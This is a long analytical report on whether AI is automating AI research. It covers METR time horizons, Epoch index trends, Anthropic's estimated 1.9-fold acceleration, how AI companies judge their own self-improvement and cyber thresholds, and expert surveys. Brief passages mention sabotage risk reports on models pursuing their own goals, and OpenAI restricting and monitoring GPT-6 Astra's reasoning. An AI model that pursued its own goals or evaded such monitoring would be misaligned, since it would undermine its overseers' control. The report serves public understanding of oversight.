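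METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks and published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This weakness matters because companies can train models most easily on work that a program can check, and a program can't check the choice of a research direction.

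Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the older chart. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them all, none involves other agents, few limit resources, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust the horizon lengths, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias grew with task length.

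In principle, a longer time horizon should show up in tests before a company reorganises its research around AI, because the company cannot hand a month-long research project to a system that fails at week-long tasks. This lead disappears because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and because METR's measurements become imprecise for tasks about as long as the shortest research projects.

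### The Epoch index and a change of slope at Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can still measure progress after models reach the top score on any one of them. Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Using data to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI keeps an internal version of the index, on which scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

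Probably nobody can tell yet whether the change from 14 to 16.4 points a year is an acceleration. The 17 per cent difference could be noise or a difference between the two versions of the index. If eight leading models appear at even intervals over a year and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the slope is about 2.2 points a year. Even if the old slope of 14 were known exactly, the new one would have to be about 30 per cent steeper to exceed it by two standard errors. With four models over six months, it would have to be nearly 80 per cent steeper.

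METR found a larger change at Anthropic. After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, it reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Considering other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

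The change is hard to see from outside Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a plot of test scores for every model Anthropic has built, in which the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Three of those models were internal and better than any the public had seen. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise an unchanged pace. He argues that only the internal models rule this out. Those models also raised the estimate of the change's size, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. METR dates the change to October 2025, but it reached the public, with an independent estimate of its size, about thirteen months later, so the index gives a late warning of acceleration.

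The cause of the change is less certain than the change itself. METR is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real progress, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

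Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." In a race, the evidence that would best show the feedback loop at work could also help a rival. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that there were some disagreements within METR's team.

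Even if METR is right about the cause, the loop may be far from sustaining itself. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress, it has raised the pace by about 70 per cent. If Anthropic's models gained 14 points in the year, that is about 4 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. A larger gain in points would make the figure lower still. The comparison is crude, because productivity may have risen more than the pace of progress if the research was getting harder, and Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale, but the error would have to be large to bring the figure up to 15 per cent.

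### What companies count as automated research

Anthropic also publishes a measure of how much of its AI research and development is automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" is one of the company's levels of automation, in which the AI system takes the lead while people supervise. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work.

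The share of work that AI leads can rise faster than its underlying ability. If AI is almost able to lead many of the projects it now assists with, a modest improvement will make the share jump. If most of the remaining work is far beyond what it can lead, the next improvement of the same size will barely change the share. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily mean producing a quarter of the progress. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggested that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, with signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The share could still rise before research accelerates, since a company has to hand work over to AI before that can speed up research, but its value as a warning depends on the ratings using the same standard each month.

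OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

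The definition leaves out how often the intern succeeds. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel OpenAI published in November, estimates how often OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeed without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A system that fails on its own at about two-thirds of day-long tasks may still do tasks of several days when someone directs it, but it will need a lot of direction. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models.

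Naam uses these data to argue against the forecasts. After adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, he puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI, and he finds about 9 minutes in similar data from Google. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are 33 times as long as the first figure and 41 times as long as the second. Some of this gap was expected, because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

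How much this tells against a threshold depends on the success rate. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

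The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, as Naam says, but the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the trend in METR's tests. The two diverged because the curve became flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks but kept failing at some short ones, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with length. The fit uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside them, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

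Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure is. A company that can easily check an agent's work, or run four attempts and keep the best, can use an agent that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If a mistake wastes a week of computing time, the company needs a success rate of 80 per cent or much more. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) also relays OpenAI's warning of a possible selection effect, since staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. The measured improvement overstates the real one if they now choose tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they now delegate harder ones.

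### Tests that do not come from the companies

Independent evidence on open-ended research is scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two case studies are too few to give a success rate, but they support a distinction in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop. It separates engineering tasks, such as writing code for an experiment and finding bugs, from scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and making sense of unexpected results. Agents that can do the engineering may still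 be poor at the scientific tasks, and the scientific tasks may limit the pace of research.

METR has also tried to measure AI systems' research ability in money. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system produces more for the money, and above it people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training faster by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

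The human cost is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's own estimates. The contest was also highly optimised by then, so improvements were hard to find. The measure is still a better warning sign than task length in one respect, because it counts the cost of experiments and of running the AI system and so shows whether a company would gain by replacing research labour with AI labour. A rise in the horizon from thousands of dollars to millions would be a sign that AI systems could take over whole projects, and it would probably appear before the acceleration did.

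### More code and longer tasks without equally fast research

Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems. Code share is a poor guide to research speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80 per cent of it without taking any of that time, the researcher can do the same work in 60 per cent of the time, which is 1.67 times as fast. If checking the AI system's code takes a quarter as long as writing it did, the researcher is only 1.43 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding and nobody had to check it, the researcher could be no more than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the work that has not been sped up limits the overall gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code became the bottleneck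 at Anthropic.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that coding agents must therefore have at least doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). If researchers had split their time equally between coding and other work, and the two were useful only in fixed proportions, then eliminating coding time would at most have doubled the amount of code they could use. They produced eight times as much, so the extra code must have been worth something to them.

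This argument holds only if a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when an AI system writes it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One reader commented on Kwa's post that their team could test more product ideas but still found good ones about as often as before. Doubling each researcher's output also wouldn't double a company's pace if experiments are the bottleneck.

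AI's effect on programmers' productivity has become difficult to measure directly. METR once ran controlled trials comparing programmers working with and without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers now rely on AI so heavily that they refuse to join the group that has to work without it. Self-reports are not a reliable substitute. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and cited its own research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

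TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that the increased activity in OpenAI's figures need not mean faster science. Whether people or agents supply the ideas may be a better sign. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, staff who worked on the main training phase said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. These are a few recollections from people inside the company, but if agents began to supply most of the central ideas, the scientific work would no longer slow down the engineering.

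### Why a smooth trend may hide a threshold

Amdahl's law also explains why the record before a threshold can look reassuring. Suppose that AI systems do a share *a* of all research tasks instantly and that people divide their time among the rest. Research then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as it did without AI. If the share rises by ten percentage points a year, this multiple goes from 1.1 at 10 per cent to 2 at 50 per cent. An exponential fitted to those five years would predict a multiple of 3.6 at 90 per cent, but the actual multiple would be 10, and at 99 per cent it would be 100, even though the rate of automation had stayed the same. If automation instead stopped at 60 per cent because the remaining tasks needed judgement that AI systems lacked, the first five years would be identical, but research would stay at 2.5 times its old speed.

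Time horizons have a similar weakness. If they double every four months, they will take about 28 months to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. But Todd reports that many people expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, because an AI system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. Extending the earlier trend cannot show when that would happen, because the models measured had not yet learned that skill. The speed-up might also never happen if longer projects need something else, such as knowing which question to ask.

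Toner and colleagues found that their workshop participants disagreed about whether progress was more likely to speed up or level off. The two camps made different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit new data into its own view. For example, one camp would see 50 per cent automation as the halfway point to something enormous, while the other would see it as the approach to a plateau. Evidence on whether AI systems take over the tasks that have so far proved hard to automate would distinguish the two views, but neither the length of a benchmark task nor the share of code that AI writes measures this directly.

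## How AI companies have judged the thresholds they set themselves

Some leading AI companies have committed to formally assessing how far AI has taken over their research. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and the companies then state whether their models have crossed them. Each assessment is a small test of whether a threshold can be recognised in advance, because the company defined the threshold before judging a real system against it.

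### Two times faster, or five

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for AI research that is reached if AI systems can replace researchers or if progress becomes much faster than it used to be. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the "Critical" level in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 wording of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

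| | Replacing researchers | Pace of progress | Baseline | How long the speed-up must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | 2 times | Both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations | Not stated; an expected doubling also counts |
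| OpenAI | An AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist | 5 times | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster | Historical rates | Not stated |

METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is nearly enough to meet Anthropic's own threshold but less than half of what OpenAI's requires. Two companies with the same acceleration could therefore honestly make opposite announcements about whether they had reached their own thresholds.

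OpenAI's condition on pace is also slow to take effect. If "several months" means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at its 2024 pace before the speed-up counts. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", the unit in which it measures the speed-up. It proposes halting when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. But two working months are more than 300 hours, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

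Anthropic's version is more precise, and more demanding than it looks. The doubling applies to the pace at which its models' overall ability improves, rather than to its researchers' productivity. In the policy's own example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years' progress at the old pace. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research alone, the overall pace would rise by only half.

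Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and must think that the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only kept the pace of progress level, since a level trend might stay level. This applies even if the easy ideas had run out and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, so that AI was making progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be. In the same revision, the company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

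Anthropic has also changed the baseline. In the February 2026 version of the policy, it compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, a period that any outsider could look up. The current baseline depends on when AI's contribution to research became "significant", which only the company can judge.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was lower when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2025), which describes the model's abilities and risks, that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the test scores below which it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore also surveyed 18 staff who used Claude heavily, and none thought the model could do the job.

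According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, by February 2026 the model scored so close to the top on most of the tests that they could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic again ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on another survey, in which none of 16 staff thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the company wrote that ruling out the threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.

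Anthropic responded by doing some of what a crossing would have required. Under the policy, a crossing obliged it to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and to explain how it had reduced those risks. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a reasonable response to a test that was becoming unreliable, because the report took little work and would be useful whether or not the model had crossed, but it did not fix the problems with Anthropic's ruling. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

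The company also published a wider risk report that month, in which it argued that the chance of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 ruling, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold for entry-level work, and the current text omits that threshold. The remaining one is further away and harder to measure, although Anthropic says in the text that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds might be sensible.

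The rulings of the following summer relied on comparisons between models. In June, Anthropic (2026) ruled that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 5, whose research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5, was not close to substituting for its research staff and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. Comparing models is a fair way to judge whether one of them could replace researchers, but a poor way to judge the pace of progress, which depends on the whole series of models, including unreleased ones. Each new model could be judged below the threshold by comparison with its predecessor even as the time between models shrank.

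### How Anthropic concluded that progress had not doubled

Anthropic addressed pace directly in its second risk report, published in August 2026. It again found that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

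*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out Anthropic's two-part argument. The company's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2." Progress had certainly sped up in 2025, but the company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused this. It added that its models had been a key factor in keeping progress at the faster pace.

METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97-fold, so "less than a factor of 2" was true by a margin of 1.5 per cent. No measurement of AI progress is nearly that precise. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who considered the question leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

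The second part of the argument is open to dispute for a different reason. If something other than AI raised the pace in 2025 and AI then kept it from falling back, analysts could disagree about how much of the present pace is due to AI. An analyst who asks what caused the original rise will attribute little of it to AI, while one who asks what would happen if the AI systems were switched off tomorrow may attribute most of it to AI. Anthropic's clarification, which took effect on 8 July, favours the first approach because it doesn't count AI that merely holds a trend steady.

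The estimates kept rising through the autumn. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, according to Zvi, which leaves open whether the true figure is above 2. In November, METR published its own figure of 1.9, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had still not designated any of its models as exceeding it.

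Since METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on the burden of proof. It had not if it must be confident that progress has doubled before declaring a crossing, but it probably had if it must be confident that progress has not doubled before denying one. Under the second reading, it might have had to say so in August. The policy sets no standard of proof for the doubling. Anthropic's older policy was stricter, requiring the company from October 2024 to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold.

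### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering, that it had met the threshold in its safety policy. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." It based the next day's declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

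Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The company had crossed the threshold on the other criterion, pace, based on a forecast.

Recognising a threshold in advance requires a forecast. Test scores lag behind the research that raises them, so a company that waits for a steeper trend is judging research it has already done. Anthropic's policy avoids that delay by counting an expected doubling in the pace of progress. But Anthropic has not told the public which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. Outsiders can't tell whether the company expects progress at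 2.1 times the old pace or at four times, and without a date or figure, no later result could show that its judgement was wrong.

Anthropic may yet supply the evidence that was missing when the declaration came out. On 5 November its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast AI was progressing inside the company and where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

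### Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI reached a ruling much faster on cybersecurity. Under its framework, a model is at the Critical level in this domain if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. A model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model.

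Before August 2026, OpenAI had assessed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. Then, over a few days, internal tests of GPT-6 Astra showed large advances in cyber attack and coding. On the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although it had not finished testing, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor the model's written reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model that month.

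OpenAI warned the public promptly, within a day of reaching its own conclusion, but the warning was not a forecast because OpenAI had already built the model and was using it. The ruling came 25 days after this first warning, so anyone who had to defend a power grid or a hospital network against such a model had less than a month to prepare before its existence was confirmed.

OpenAI could act on doubt alone because the precautions were minor compared with the danger. If Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, the company would have lost a few weeks of some internal work. If it had waited for proof, it would have had to study a possibly dangerous system under weaker controls. Acting on doubt is much harder when the concern is that AI is accelerating AI research. Nobody can test for that on an isolated computer over a few weeks, so the doubt may last for many months, as it did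 at Anthropic. The obvious precaution against a runaway acceleration is also to slow the research down, which makes a company lose its position in the race.

Cyber ability also suits this kind of ruling because it is a property of a particular model. Testers can have the model try to break into a well-defended target. One success shows that it has the ability, even if its average score is poor. No single demonstration could show that automation has doubled AI progress, because that claim is about a trend and its cause.

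If Anthropic had used OpenAI's standard in August, an estimate of 1.97 would surely have counted as "cannot rule out", and the case for treating the threshold as crossed would have come three months earlier. This difference is unrelated to how either company words its thresholds, and a reader of their policies could easily miss it.

### Who checks the ruling

In each of these cases, the developer judged itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders oversees the framework and advises on safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 revision, finds that Google DeepMind also relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

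Anthropic has committed to bringing in an outside reviewer when a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for AI research and redactions prevent the public from assessing the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a ruling of "not crossed" also spares it a compulsory review of that ruling. It has invited METR to review its reports without being obliged to, and METR has used that access to disagree with it publicly. METR depends on AI companies for such access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

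OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities. Its assessments of AI self-improvement have had less scrutiny. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

### What a developer gains or loses by declaring a crossing

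According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company crossed the next threshold without adequate safeguards. That gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find that it had crossed. Under the current policy, crossing a threshold instead commits Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report on all of this, subject to outside review. Anthropic recommends more for the industry, such as security that would hold against the best-resourced states and controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around, but it will not commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

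A company can more easily be honest about crossing a threshold when less happens as a result. Anthropic's old threshold might have stopped a dangerous project if the company had been willing to say that it had crossed it. The new one works more as a public signal. This change may help a government trying to recognise the threshold, since the company has less reason to hide what it knows, but it's a loss for anyone who hoped that declaring a crossing would itself slow development.

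A company can also gain financially from declaring that it has crossed a threshold. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe in that plan would take a crossing as evidence that it was working. The filing that contained the ruling also set the price range for the shares, and the top of that range valued Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

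Anthropic also had reasons of the opposite kind to disclose it. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, and METR had published its findings five days earlier. Publicity also exposed Anthropic to criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, says the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

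These mixed motives make the declaration hard for a rival to interpret. A company would have reason to publish Anthropic's sentence if it had strong evidence of acceleration, but also if its evidence was weak and it had cautious lawyers and shares to sell. Anthropic has not published the forecasts that would show how strong its evidence is.

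## What experts expect and whether they could agree on a warning

Outsiders who cannot see Anthropic's forecasts can ask experts for theirs. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on the automation of AI research. The participants were AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent that year, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower change.

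Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now, but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

### Four pictures of automation

Participants often misunderstood each other because they imagined automation differently. In the *explosion*, AI at first makes research perhaps 20 per cent more productive, then ten, a hundred and a thousand times more as it takes over harder tasks. Faster research soon removes any obstacles. In the *fizzle*, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to drive further improvement, and AI's abilities level off early.

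In the *Amdahl's law* picture, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot do some other work, such as devising whole research programmes, so progress is limited by how fast people do that work. In the *expanding pie* picture, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

| Picture | Work left for people | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Shrinks to nothing | Keeps speeding up |
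| Fizzle | Shrinks | Levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | The same hard tasks | Faster, but limited by those tasks |
| Expanding pie | New tasks keep appearing | Possibly very fast |

In all four, AI does a growing share of today's research tasks, at least at first, so a figure like Anthropic's 26 per cent fits any of them. A record of the tasks people still do would be more informative, especially if it showed whether new tasks were replacing old ones. A rival who could see only the pace of progress might not be able to tell an explosion from an expanding pie.

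Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away contrary evidence. For example, the leading models of 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would catch up once developers built better ones. Believers in fast progress could also point to the rising share of research tasks that AI can do. A sceptic could reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and score, so automating them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

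Both replies are reasonable, but either could be wrong. If poor tools are to blame, models should master computer use soon after good tools appear. If AI has taken over only the tasks that are easy to score, its progress should stall when those run out. But neither camp has to say when this will happen, so both can keep waiting to be proved right. The same data would be more useful if each camp had named in advance a result and a date that would change its mind.

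Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside a fully automated laboratory. Some found it self-evident that AI capable of doing AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. In that case, governments could respond after automation inside a company but before serious effects elsewhere. This delay would matter a great deal to a rival, because a decisive advantage depends on what the leader's systems can do outside the company.

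The workshop produced a list of indicators. Some are broad abilities that AI probably needs before it can automate much research, such as completing long tasks, coping with "messy" tasks whose goals are vague, and learning new skills on the job. Others are tests of how well AI does AI research, which Toner and colleagues divide into engineering, running experiments, generating ideas and setting research strategy. They knew of no tests for generating ideas or setting strategy, so little evidence about those abilities might appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI improves at engineering and running experiments. Companies could also report how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, or the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. Such figures would reflect real work but would probably lag behind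 AI's abilities.

Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and relatively easy to collect: the length of tasks that AI can complete, the pace of research progress, and researchers' impressions. Problems arose with all three within a year. METR's test suite had too few long tasks, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence about its pace of research, and its staff's impressions of their own productivity far exceeded METR's estimate of the company's progress.

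### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Ten were personal contacts or people other participants recommended. Researchers who accept such an invitation probably take the subject more seriously than those who decline, so the number who held a given view is a poor guide to opinion across the field.

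Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them thought that having ideas would be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can easily produce many of both.

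Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Company researchers have seen progress up close, and one recalled years of objections that proved false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics face the opposite pressure. One student said that a university researcher who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Because incentives may affect what both groups say, it is hard for an outsider to decide how much weight to give the company researchers' greater knowledge.

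Field and colleagues say that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Their detailed results are less lopsided. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances.

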